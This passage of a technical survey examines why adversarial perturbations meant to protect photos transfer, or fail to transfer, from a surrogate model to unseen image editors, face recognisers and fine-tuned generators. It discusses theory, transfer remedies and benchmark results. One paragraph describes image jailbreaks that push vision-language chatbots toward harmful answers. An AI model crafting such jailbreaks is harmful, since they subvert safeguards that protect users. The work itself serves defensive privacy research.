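Even a small $A$ can be far better than chance. In a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels with slopes of equal size, random signs typically achieve about 0.1% of the best gain, which is what a white-box protector would get. A surrogate with the right sign for 55% of the values achieves 10%, roughly 90 times as much. A perturbation can therefore do much better than the random-noise control on an unseen model and still be too weak to protect the picture.

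$A$ also leaves out the size of the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues point out that a target with small gradients is hard to disturb, however well the surrogate matches it.

### Where the approximation fails

The linear approximation ignores curvature. Suppose the target's loss changes by $r - 20r^2$ when the protector moves a distance $r$ in the chosen direction. The approximation predicts an increase of $r$. At 4/255 the actual increase is 69% of that, and at 16/255 the loss is lower than for the original image. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can hold for larger perturbations if the model is nearly linear.

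PGD recomputes the surrogate's gradient at every step, so later steps depend on curvature in the surrogate's loss that the target may not share. The value of $A$ at the original picture may therefore be a poor guide to the finished perturbation.

The untargeted encoder loss has zero slope at $\delta = 0$, so the protector can instead compare how the two encoders' outputs change. For the target encoder, the change is approximately $J_t\delta$, where the Jacobian $J_t$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each colour value.

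A perturbation can raise a model's loss without making an edit fail or a face recogniser give the wrong name. The recogniser keeps giving the right name until the embedding has moved far enough, so 60% of the possible increase in loss might be enough on one target but not on another.

### Why the slopes agree

The main explanations date from 2017 to 2019, and their first tests used mostly small classifiers. Before then, Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that perturbations transfer because different models learn similar functions (as recounted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

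Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed perturbation:

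$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Some features are useful but not robust, meaning that they predict the class well on ordinary pictures but a faint pattern can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use these features. Two models trained on similar data probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature will affect both models.

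To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed small training photographs until a standard classifier put them in a different class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify the class. This is strong evidence that the patterns are in the data, but two models share a weakness only if both have learned them. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

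Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied transfer geometrically in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. If a perturbation with an $L_2$ limit needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest first-order gain to succeed, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can work. At $\alpha = 0.15$, that is up to 44 directions. Perturbations can transfer between models with different gradients if some of these directions work on both.

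Tramèr and colleagues tested transfer between two fully connected networks for handwritten digits and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source network, of which 25 also fooled the target. Between two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the source and 2 of those also fooled the target. The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, which are the more common type in vision.

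They also measured how far a digit has to move before a network changes its answer. In the direction that fooled the source network, the average distance was 1.64, and the target's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the source's. The perturbations they used had a length of 5 and usually went well past both boundaries, a margin that a perturbation lacks if it only just fools the source network.

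Some perturbations transferred without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s towards 7s, and 7s towards 3s, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. This supports the view that part of the shared weakness comes from the data.

Transfer can fail even when both models are accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues changed two central pixels in each digit image so that the product of their values revealed the digit. A quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values, relied on this product, while a linear model could not use it. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but those that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

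Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate's complexity affects transfer. A surrogate that fits its training data very closely can have an irregular loss with many local peaks, and PGD may stop at a peak that the same kind of model trained on different examples doesn't have. In experiments with handwritten 8s and 9s, perturbations made on simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment, measured before any attack, also correlated with how much of the white-box error the transferred perturbations achieved.

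These explanations are compatible. Models trained on similar data can learn the same features, which gives their gradients similar directions, and a simple surrogate makes those directions easier to find. The 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* still lists shared knowledge and overlapping subspaces among the reasons for transfer.

### Tests on larger vision models

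The early results came from large perturbations of very small images. A perturbation of length 5 changes a typical pixel by about 46/255 when spread over the 784 pixels of a digit, but changes a typical value by only 3/255 when spread over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested transfer at this smaller scale. They fitted a linear readout to each of 14 vision networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models, to predict activity in areas of the human brain. The resulting models were similarly accurate, but perturbations made on one standard model with an $L_\infty$ limit of 3/255 generally did not transfer to others. In the matching $L_2$ analysis, the directions to which different models were most sensitive were nearly orthogonal, so the first-order account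 also predicts little transfer.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed pictures to resist such perturbations. At the small size limit, perturbations made on these robust networks transferred somewhat better, though they were weak. The researchers then raised the limit for each source network until the perturbation had a fixed effect on that network. Robust networks needed much larger perturbations to reach this effect, and these transferred reliably, especially to other robust networks. Random noise of the same size did not fully account for the effect.

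This second experiment used larger limits for the robust networks, so it does not compare networks at equal visibility. Its outputs are also predicted brain responses rather than names or edited pictures. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that good vision models automatically share the small perturbations to which they are most sensitive.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers. Perturbations could transfer between robust models with different architectures, but they transferred weakly between a robust and a non-robust model, even when both had the same architecture. How a model is trained may therefore matter more than its architecture. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, because adversarial training discourages models from using fragile features and may leave robust models relying on more similar features. *PubDef* (2023), a defence against perturbations made on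 public models, also reports some evidence that perturbations from robustly trained sources lie in a low-dimensional space.

### Changing the input or the internal representation

Two models can give the same outputs while storing information differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why changes to internal representations transfer less well than changes to inputs.

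They consider a network $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation, and a second network with

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^T w.$$

The matrix $Q$ cancels out, so both networks give the same output for every picture, and any change to the pixels affects them equally. But adding a change $r$ directly to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot r$ and the second by $w \cdot Qr$. For example, let $w = r = (1, 0)$, and let $Q$ rotate the plane by 90 degrees. The first output changes by 1, while the second doesn't change.

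For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the perturbation's effect on the second network is a fraction of its effect on the first. This fraction averages zero and has a typical size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 256-by-256 picture has 4,096 dimensions, which gives a typical size of about 1%.

Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Changes to the input transferred well, but changes to internal layers mostly fooled only the network they were made for, although those made at the first layer occasionally transferred. Raising the size limit made the changes more effective on the source network but did not improve transfer.

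A protector can alter only pixels, even when the loss measures an internal feature. The negative result therefore does not apply directly to the encoder attack or to Fawkes. If two encoders differ only by a rotation, they store the same response in different coordinates, so a pixel change moves both latents by the same distance. Transfer fails instead when the encoders respond to different patterns in the picture.

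The distinction is less clear for vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues regard a picture as closer to an internal change for the language model, because an encoder and an adapter insert it among the model's activations. They give this as a reason two earlier studies could not transfer image jailbreaks, pictures designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The jailbreaks did transfer between models whose representations were similar after the adapter. A photo's protection against one chatbot could also fail to transfer to others, although disrupting a description is probably easier than producing a particular harmful answer.

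### What the usual remedies change

Several techniques replace $\text{sign}(g_s)$ with the sign of an average, so that slopes peculiar to one model or one point tend to cancel.

An ensemble averages the gradients of several surrogates. Suppose a second surrogate in the four-value example has the gradient $(2, 1, 2, 1)$. Used alone, this gradient achieves 69% of the possible gain because its second sign is wrong. Averaging it with the first surrogate's gradient gives $(1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1)$, which has every sign right and achieves 100%. Averaging works here because the two gradients have wrong signs for different values. If both had the wrong sign for the same value, the average would too.

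Gupta and colleagues found no apparent improvement when they increased the number of source models from one to seven. The models differed only in random seed, so they may have made many of the same mistakes. An ensemble of face recognisers with different architectures and training data would be a better test for a protector.

Momentum averages over the steps of a single run. The protector keeps a running total of past gradients, usually after scaling each one, and uses its sign:

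$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + g_k.$$

If the slopes for one colour value are 1, 1 and −1.5 in three successive steps and $\mu = 1$, they total 0.5, so the third update with momentum keeps the same direction, while plain PGD would reverse. Gu and colleagues describe this as stabilising the updates, and cite a later version that also uses gradients from neighbouring points. Momentum can smooth out small bends in the surrogate's loss, but it cannot correct a slope that has the wrong sign throughout the run.

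With random input transformations, the protector shifts, resizes or otherwise changes the picture before each gradient calculation, then averages the results:

$$\bar{g}_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\delta L_s\big(T_i(x+\delta)\big).$$

When gradients are averaged over shifted copies of an image, those that reverse sign after a one-pixel shift largely cancel. The gradients that stay the same remain, and other models may be more likely to share them. A perturbation that still works under these transformations may nevertheless fail to transfer to another model.

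Looking for flatter optima changes which perturbation the search finds. Suppose the surrogate has a sharp peak with loss $10 - 4r^2$ and a flatter one with loss $9 - r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the peak. Plain PGD would select the sharp peak because its maximum loss is higher. If both peaks are shifted by one unit in the target model, the perturbation from the sharp peak has a loss of 6 there, and the one from the flatter peak has a loss of 8.

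Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, apply this idea to photo protection. Their method, TDAE, adds a penalty on the steepness of the loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -L_s(x+\delta) + \lambda \|\nabla_\delta L_s(x+\delta)\|_2.$$

The method estimates the penalty by taking a small step of length $h$ in the direction of the gradient and dividing the rise in loss by $h$. This needs a second gradient calculation in each iteration but avoids second derivatives. The original aim was to penalise the steepest slope anywhere nearby, which would take much more computation. A small slope at one point is necessary for flatness, as the paper acknowledges, but not sufficient, since the top of a sharp peak is also level.

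Adding this penalty to the encoder attack, with InstructPix2Pix as the surrogate, lowered the PSNR between protected and unprotected edits by 0.66 dB on InstructPix2Pix itself, 0.77 dB on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.70 dB on Stable Diffusion 3. A lower PSNR means more disruption. Since the improvement was almost as large on the surrogate as on the other two models, the penalty may have made the perturbation stronger in general without making it much more transferable.

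TDAE also changes the text embedding, the set of vectors that represents the instruction. At regular intervals, it holds the picture fixed and searches for a small change to the embedding that makes the edit work again. It then updates the perturbation using the new embedding. Zhang, Dong and colleagues reason that different editing models represent the same words slightly differently, so a perturbation that works for only one representation is unlikely to transfer. But the search covers only nearby embeddings, and another model may use a different text encoder.

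A feature-level loss takes $g_s$ from an internal layer instead of the final output. This can help if the surrogate and target have similar early features but different later layers. Gupta and colleagues found limited transfer at the first layer, which is consistent with this, although they changed the activations directly.

An adversarially trained surrogate supplies a different gradient from the start. During training, its developers minimise the worst loss within a size limit:

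$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

A robust model depends less on fragile features, so PGD has to find patterns that still work without them. Other models are more likely to use those patterns too. The drawback for a protector is that the perturbations are larger. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that larger perturbations from robust networks changed what the picture appeared to show, for example by making a face look more or less like a face. This was useful for their study of the brain, but the owner of a portrait would probably reject such a change.

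Perturbations made on standard surrogates had little effect on robust targets. Shan's weaker results for Fawkes against a much more robust tracker fit this pattern.

### Shared parts in image generators

An image editor passes the picture through several components, so two editors can share some weaknesses and differ in others. For an encoder attack, the important quantity is the change in the latent:

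$$\Delta z = \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x).$$

If the target editor uses the same encoder with the same weights and receives the same file, $\Delta z$ is identical in both editors. This holds exactly for a perturbation of any size, without a linear approximation. A shared encoder therefore makes transfer likely, even if one editor has a U-Net and the other a diffusion transformer.

Changing the latent still doesn't guarantee that the edit fails. To first order, a change $\Delta z$ raises the target's loss by $u_t \cdot \Delta z$, where $u_t$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the latent. If $\Delta z = (2, 0)$, the loss rises by 2 for a denoiser with $u_t = (1, 1)$ but doesn't change for one with $u_t = (0, 3)$.

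If the protector has tuned $\Delta z$ to the surrogate's denoiser, replacing that denoiser can remove much of the protection even when the encoder stays the same.

The encoder attack relied on a known latent change $\Delta z$, which no longer holds for a new encoder with a different latent space. The perturbation $\delta$ instead changes the latent by approximately $J_t\delta$, where $J_t$ is the new encoder's Jacobian, which may respond weakly to the patterns in $\delta$. Some transfer is still possible if both encoders learned to preserve similar visual details. Keeping the old denoiser's architecture would not restore the original latent change.

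Wang and colleagues tested a related case with systems that answer questions about pictures. They changed only the image encoder and kept the language model and the component connecting the two fixed. Perturbations made on CLIP, a standard encoder, transferred weakly to robust encoders even though everything after the encoder was the same.

If the target's encoder is public, the protector can measure $\Delta z$ by encoding the original and protected pictures once each, without running an edit. An encoder attack will probably fail if the change is very small. A larger change makes success more likely, but the protector still has to run the complete editor to find out whether the denoiser can compensate for it.

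## How far protection carries to unseen models in tests

A protected picture's score on an unseen editor means little by itself, because some editors react strongly to any small change in a picture and others hardly react. A reader also needs scores for the unprotected picture, the picture with random noise, and the picture with a perturbation optimised against that editor. None of the tests below includes all three, but a reader can piece some of them together from several papers.

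### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

Lee and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They optimised every perturbation against Stable Diffusion 1.5, then edited 500 generated pictures with that model and four other editors. The first number in each cell below is the PSNR between the edits of the protected and unprotected pictures. The second is the similarity between the edited picture and its source, measured with CLIP, an image encoder that responds more to content than to exact pixels. Lower values on both measures mean more disruption.

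| Method and cap | 1.5 (surrogate) | 1.4 | 2.0 | InstructPix2Pix | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – / 0.744 | – / 0.743 | – / 0.694 | – / 0.810 | – / 0.768 |
| Encoder attack, 16/255 | 14.75 / 0.677 | 15.46 / 0.663 | 12.48 / 0.606 | 16.02 / 0.774 | 19.24 / 0.733 |
| Diffusion attack, 16/255 | 14.71 / 0.662 | 15.54 / 0.675 | 12.73 / 0.628 | 15.89 / 0.788 | 18.71 / 0.723 |
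| Semantic Attack, 16/255 | 16.28 / 0.705 | 14.91 / 0.701 | 12.79 / 0.656 | 17.26 / 0.773 | 20.01 / 0.738 |
| FastProtect, 22/255 | 16.44 / 0.702 | 17.93 / 0.699 | 14.01 / 0.648 | 17.96 / 0.782 | 20.65 / 0.746 |
| Universal pattern, 10/255 | 14.19 / 0.673 | 14.18 / 0.675 | 12.17 / 0.616 | 15.36 / 0.729 | 17.63 / 0.720 |

Versions 1.4 and 1.5 have the same architecture and similar training, so the test on 1.4 is close to a repeat of the test on the surrogate. Semantic Attack did better on 1.4 than on 1.5, the version it was made for. On a second set, of real photographs, its scores were almost equal (16.82 dB on 1.4 and 16.72 dB on 1.5), so the advantage on the first set was probably due to chance.

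On version 2.0, the PSNR of all five methods is 2.0 to 3.5 dB lower than on the surrogate. The lower values are more likely due to version 2.0 changing pictures more in general than to stronger protection, since its edits resemble the source less even without protection. Compared with unprotected edits, protection lowers the CLIP similarity by 0.038 to 0.088 on version 2.0 and by 0.039 to 0.082 on version 1.5. Most of the effect therefore seems to carry over between these versions, but there is no good evidence that it is stronger on version 2.0.

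An operator may change the wording as well as the model. Lee and colleagues had a language model expand the instructions, for example turning "a man with a hat" into a longer description with soft light and blurred leaves. On version 2.0, the encoder attack lowered CLIP similarity almost as much with the longer instructions (0.087) as with the short ones (0.088). The universal pattern lowered it by 0.073 with the longer instructions and 0.078 with the short ones.

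### InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3

InstructPix2Pix is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to follow written instructions. In the table above, all five methods are 1.0 to 1.5 dB weaker on it than on the surrogate. The CLIP results are less uniform. The universal pattern does slightly better on InstructPix2Pix than on the surrogate. The encoder attack appears to transfer poorly in the table, where it lowers similarity by 0.067 on the surrogate but only 0.036 on InstructPix2Pix. On the real photographs it appears to transfer very well, lowering similarity by 0.062 on the surrogate and 0.103 on InstructPix2Pix.

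Stable Diffusion 3 has a diffusion transformer and a new encoder, and all five methods are 3.4 to 4.5 dB weaker against it. Part of that drop may be because the model is harder to disturb. Lee and colleagues did not optimise perturbations against Stable Diffusion 3 for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in their TDAE experiments. They used 100 pictures (35 portraits, 35 landscapes and 30 artworks), each with its own instruction. They probably capped perturbations at 0.03, or about 7.65/255, because several of their baseline scores are identical to those of Dong and colleagues, who used that cap. The table gives the PSNR between edits of the protected and unprotected pictures. For each target model, the first column gives results for perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the second gives results for perturbations made on the target itself.

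| Method | SD3, made on 1.4 | SD3, made on SD3 | InstructPix2Pix, made on 1.4 | InstructPix2Pix, made on InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 20.72 | 18.14 | 16.83 | 16.15 |
| Encoder attack with flatness penalty | 19.94 | 17.62 | 16.20 | 15.49 |
| Diffusion attack | 21.22 | 18.43 | 18.33 | 17.84 |
| Diffusion attack with TDAE | 20.04 | 17.38 | 17.67 | 16.79 |
| Semantic Attack | 20.90 | 17.85 | 17.69 | 16.57 |
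| Semantic Attack with TDAE | 19.86 | 16.53 | 16.86 | 15.32 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, the transferred perturbations score 2.3 to 3.3 dB worse than those made on the target model, which means they cause roughly half the squared error. On InstructPix2Pix, the gap is only 0.5 to 1.5 dB.

TDAE improves every score but barely narrows the gap between unseen and surrogate models. Adding it to Semantic Attack lowers the PSNR on Stable Diffusion 3 from 20.90 to 19.86 and raises LPIPS, where higher values here mean more disruption, from 0.3634 to 0.3789. But PSNR falls further when Stable Diffusion 3 is also the surrogate, so the gap grows from 3.05 to 3.33 dB. The gap on Stable Diffusion 3 shrinks by 0.13 dB for the diffusion attack and 0.26 dB for the encoder attack, but on InstructPix2Pix it widens for all three methods. Like its flatness penalty alone, the full method seems mainly to make perturbations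 stronger.

Tests of its separate parts fit this reading. With InstructPix2Pix as the surrogate, the flatness penalty lowers Semantic Attack's PSNR on Stable Diffusion 3 from 20.98 to 20.03, and changing the text embedding lowers it to 20.26. Together they lower it to 19.64, a gain of 1.34 dB, compared with 1.25 dB on the surrogate. For the diffusion attack, some of the gain may also come from a more visible perturbation. TDAE reduces the PSNR between the original and protected pictures from 36.04 to 35.09 dB, or about 24% more squared error. For Semantic Attack, squared error increases by only 7%.

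Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to Stable Diffusion 3 to that model's greater robustness. Transfer in the other direction is indeed much better. A Semantic Attack perturbation made on Stable Diffusion 3 scores 15.75 dB on Stable Diffusion 1.4, close to the 15.21 dB for one made on 1.4 itself.

On version 1.4, a perturbation made on InstructPix2Pix does slightly worse than one made on Stable Diffusion 3, with a PSNR of 16.84 dB against 16.63 dB. This is odd because the encoder attack uses only the encoder, and InstructPix2Pix kept the encoder of the older Stable Diffusion models, while Stable Diffusion 3 has a new one. The InstructPix2Pix perturbation should therefore do clearly better. Perhaps version 1.4 gives a very different edit after almost any small change to the image, in which case its PSNR cannot separate good transfer from poor transfer.

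A random-noise control on version 1.4 would help to settle this. Gu and colleagues ran one, at a similar cap, only on Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix. On Stable Diffusion 3, the five unmodified baselines that Zhang, Dong and their co-authors transferred from version 1.4 scored 20.7 to 22.0 dB, no better than the 20.8 dB for noise, but their LPIPS was higher, at 0.326 to 0.363 against 0.280. On InstructPix2Pix, they scored 16.7 to 18.3 dB against 19.8 dB for noise, with an LPIPS of 0.304 to 0.393 against 0.195. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different pictures, but the evidence for real transfer is much stronger for InstructPix2Pix than for Stable Diffusion 3.

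### Could the operator still get the edit?

The objection that a very different edit can still satisfy the operator also applies to transfer tests. In one TDAE example, with Stable Diffusion 3 as the surrogate and InstructPix2Pix as the target, the instruction was to turn a fisheye lens into a pinhole. Zhang and colleagues report that the editor carried out the instruction on the protected picture, but the colours shifted from blue to dark grey, which they present as a sign of disruption. The operator would still have the requested pinhole and could probably correct the colours.

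Dong and colleagues also measured transfer using the success rate from their two automated judges. They gave every method the same cap and 100 optimisation steps.

| Method | SD3, made on SD3 | SD3, made on InstructPix2Pix | InstructPix2Pix, made on InstructPix2Pix | InstructPix2Pix, made on SD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 63% | 37% | 75% | 51% |
| Diffusion attack | 67% | 31% | 69% | 52% |
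| Semantic Attack | 70% | 42% | 66% | 50% |
| SIFM | 79% | 49% | 83% | 62% |

SIFM has the highest rate in every column. Its rate on InstructPix2Pix is 62%, so the judges did not count 38 edits in 100 as spoiled, compared with 17 when the protector knows the target. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rate falls by 30 points. With 100 pictures, sampling error could move each rate by about ten points, so SIFM's seven-point lead over Semantic Attack on Stable Diffusion 3 may be due to chance, but the 30-point fall almost certainly isn't.

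The rates have no unprotected baseline. Editors sometimes fail even without a perturbation, and those failures count as successful protection. The lowest transferred rate on Stable Diffusion 3 suggests a rough upper bound: at most about 31% of the unprotected edits would have failed, unless the diffusion attack helped the editor. SIFM spoiled about 18 additional edits in 100 if the true figure is near that bound, and almost 49 if it is near zero. Judging the unprotected edits with the same two models would settle the question with little extra work.

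The diffusion attack's 52% in the last column is also uncertain, because all five similarity scores beside it match the TDAE results for a different method, the encoder attack with a flatness penalty. One of the two papers probably has a row in the wrong place. The papers also share several authors and many baseline scores, so they are not independent evidence.

PSNR predicts the success rate poorly, as it did in the tests on known models. When the perturbations are transferred to Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder attack has a slightly lower PSNR than SIFM (20.76 against 21.14 dB), which should mean stronger protection, but its success rate is 12 points lower.

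The success rate can also miss protection that matters to the owner. Lee and colleagues show edits of images protected by their universal pattern that follow the prompt but lose the original man, cow or deer. Suppose an operator tries to place a woman from a photo on a beach and gets a clean picture of somebody else there. A judge who checks only the instruction and the image quality would say the protection failed, but the woman would probably be satisfied. For portraits, transfer tests should check separately whether the edit follows the instruction and whether it still shows the same person.

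### FLUX and masked editing

FLUX 1.0 is another editor built on a diffusion transformer. Lee and colleagues tested protection against it in masked editing, or inpainting, with 30 pictures, three from each of ten classes. DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and DiffVax used Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting as their surrogate. The universal pattern was made with the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and without masks, so even the first column tests it on a task it was not made for. Each cell gives PSNR and then LPIPS between edits of the protected and unprotected pictures. Lower PSNR and higher LPIPS mean more disruption.

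| Method | Version 1.5 Inpainting | Version 2.0 Inpainting | FLUX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGuard | 18.10 / 0.448 | 18.48 / 0.431 | 25.84 / 0.317 |
| AdvPaint | 15.16 / 0.556 | 15.27 / 0.553 | 22.67 / 0.447 |
| DiffVax | 17.64 / 0.357 | 16.42 / 0.413 | 18.35 / 0.413 |
| Universal pattern | 17.51 / 0.488 | 17.24 / 0.498 | 20.60 / 0.489 |

Every method protects less well on FLUX, as measured by PSNR. DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, which optimise a separate perturbation for each picture, weaken the most, with their squared error falling to about a sixth of its value on the surrogate. DiffVax weakens by only 0.7 dB, perhaps because its network learned patterns that work across many pictures and are less specific to one editor.

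The universal pattern and DiffVax did not weaken on unseen models, as measured by LPIPS. On a second benchmark, which used real photographs, DiffVax weakened from 0.493 to 0.409, while the universal pattern fell only from 0.555 to 0.536.

The universal pattern's steady LPIPS may have little to do with FLUX. An inpainting model keeps the unmasked part of the picture, including any perturbation in it. The comparison edit has no perturbation there, so the two outputs differ even if FLUX redraws the masked region perfectly. On the 500 pictures in the earlier test, the LPIPS between the original and protected pictures was 0.355 before any editing. The PSNR was 29.4 dB, so the pattern would add much less to the pixel error. Scoring only the redrawn region would show how much of the effect comes from a failed edit.

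Testing a perturbation optimised on FLUX itself would show whether FLUX is hard to disrupt in general or whether these particular perturbations work poorly on it. This matters to a protector because a better surrogate can help only in the second case.

The newest image editors in these experiments are FLUX 1.0 and Stable Diffusion 3, both first released in 2024. SPIN dates from 2026, but Gu and colleagues tested its perturbations on the editors they were made for, Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix. Its high success rates with new instructions are therefore not direct evidence that its protection carries to other models.

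### Systems that researchers do not control

An owner's photo may end up in a commercial service that doesn't disclose its components. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish laboratory tests on models that researchers run themselves from external tests on commercial services or with human users. They conclude that there is still little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks.

Face recognition has the longest record of protections designed for unknown targets. Of the 13 filters in the survey that add faint pixel changes, 11 have a black-box label, including Fawkes and LowKey, but the label does not show how often the unknown recogniser failed. For 12 of the 13, the survey's deployment-readiness column lists only that the filter runs on the owner's device before upload, so it does not show which services the filter has been tested on.

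Two of the 11 are GeoShield and ReasonBreak, both from 2026. VIP, a third method for multimodal models, is labelled white-box. For an owner worried about closed chatbots, the labels on GeoShield and ReasonBreak are more encouraging, but a success rate would be far more useful, along with the chatbot's version and the test date. A company can replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name, and earlier results may then no longer hold.

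The same applies to the animation services that DORMANT targets and to the generators that IDProtector is meant to disrupt, which copy a face from a reference photo. If two of these generators process the photo with the same face encoder, success against both shows only that the perturbation works on that encoder.

Tests on closed services need more controls than tests on downloaded models. The service may compress or resize an upload, so protection could fail because of this processing rather than poor transfer. The service may also refuse a request under its own rules, and counting refusals as successful protection would overstate the effect. Running the unprotected photo through the same service on the same day would catch both problems. If a chatbot locates 60 of 100 unprotected photos and 30 of the protected ones, the perturbation has prevented 30 of the 60 correct answers. A reader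 who saw only the result for the protected photos might think it had prevented 70.

### Why transfer scores can mislead

Protection carries over well to close relatives of the surrogate and much less well to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Lee and colleagues call their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 and on InstructPix2Pix black-box, the same term they use for Stable Diffusion 3. Under the survey's definitions, editors that share components with the surrogate are gray-box. The distinction matters to owners because the scores are best where the operator's model overlaps most with the surrogate. An average over all the "unseen" editors would mostly reflect the close relatives.

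Large budgets make comparisons between papers unreliable, and EditShield is an extreme case. Dong and colleagues made its perturbations directly on InstructPix2Pix with a cap of 0.03, and it was the weakest of the eight methods there, at 19.04 dB (lower is better). In a test by Lee and colleagues on other pictures, EditShield perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 14.42 dB on InstructPix2Pix, better than every other method they compared. The transferred perturbations therefore appear to beat those made on the target model by 4.6 dB. Lee and colleagues' usual cap for methods that optimise each picture separately is 16/255, about twice Dong and colleagues' cap, which may explain much of the difference.

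LPIPS has a further problem outside inpainting. If an editor follows the instruction perfectly but leaves the faint perturbation visible in the result, the edits of the protected and original pictures would differ by roughly as much as the pictures themselves. A reader could mistake this difference for protection.

In some transfer tests, the difference between the edits of the protected and original pictures is little or no larger than the difference between the pictures themselves. With the encoder attack at 16/255, the LPIPS distance is 0.471 between the pictures and only 0.452 between their edits on Stable Diffusion 3. For FastProtect the two values are 0.360 and 0.370. For the diffusion attack in the TDAE experiments, made on InstructPix2Pix and tested on Stable Diffusion 3, they are 0.226 and 0.245. The universal pattern does better. Its distance rises from 0.355 to 0.467, so the editor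 must have added some disruption. For the other three, LPIPS gives almost no evidence that the operator failed to get the edit.

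## When the target model is fine-tuned on the protected images

An operator who fine-tunes a model on protected pictures changes its weights from $\theta_0$, which the protector optimised against, to $\theta'$. The protector wants the fine-tuned model to depict the person badly, but $\theta'$ doesn't exist until the operator has trained on the published pictures, and it depends partly on the perturbations.

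### The two-level problem

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write this as one optimisation inside another. For $N$ photos $x_i$ with perturbations $\delta_i$, the protector solves

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta', x_i) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta' = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{ft}}(\theta, x_i + \delta_i).$$

$L$ is the denoising loss and $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the loss the operator minimises during fine-tuning. The inner problem uses the protected photos, because those are the ones the operator has. The outer problem uses the clean photos, because the aim is a model that cannot reproduce the real person. The perturbations therefore affect the outer loss only through the weights:

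$$\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta', x) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \delta}\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta', x).$$

To compute the first factor exactly, the protector would have to backpropagate through the whole fine-tuning run. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MetaCloak* that most current machines don't have enough memory to do this for a run of 1,000 steps.

If the protector freezes the weights at $\theta_0$, the first factor is zero, so nothing is left to optimise. Frozen methods such as AdvDM therefore maximise $L(\theta_0, x_i + \delta_i)$ instead, the original model's loss on the protected photo. This leaves out how the perturbations change the weights. It also treats each photo separately, although the operator will train one model on all of them.

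A perturbation that raises the frozen model's loss can leave the fine-tuned model unchanged, as an example with a single weight $\theta$ shows. Suppose the loss on a picture with value $x$ is $(\theta - x)^2$, so fine-tuning moves $\theta$ to the average of the training pictures. The owner has two photos with values 0.9 and 1.1, the original weight is 1, and each photo can change by at most 0.1. A protector using the frozen model pushes the photos away from 1, to 0.8 and 1.2. The frozen model's average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the average of the photos is still 1, so the operator gets the same model as from the clean photos. If the protector instead moves both photos up, to 1.0 and 1.2, the frozen model's loss rises only to 0.02, but fine-tuning moves the weight to 1.1, which doubles the average loss on the clean photos from 0.01 to 0.02.

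### Anti-DreamBooth: a fixed surrogate or an alternating one

DreamBooth is a popular way to fine-tune an image generator on about four photos of a person. The operator pairs the photos with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", so that the rare word "sks" comes to stand for that person. A second loss term uses pictures of other people that the original model generated, which keeps the generator from forgetting what people in general look like.

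Le and colleagues propose two ways to approximate the two-level problem. The first, FSMG, uses a fixed surrogate:

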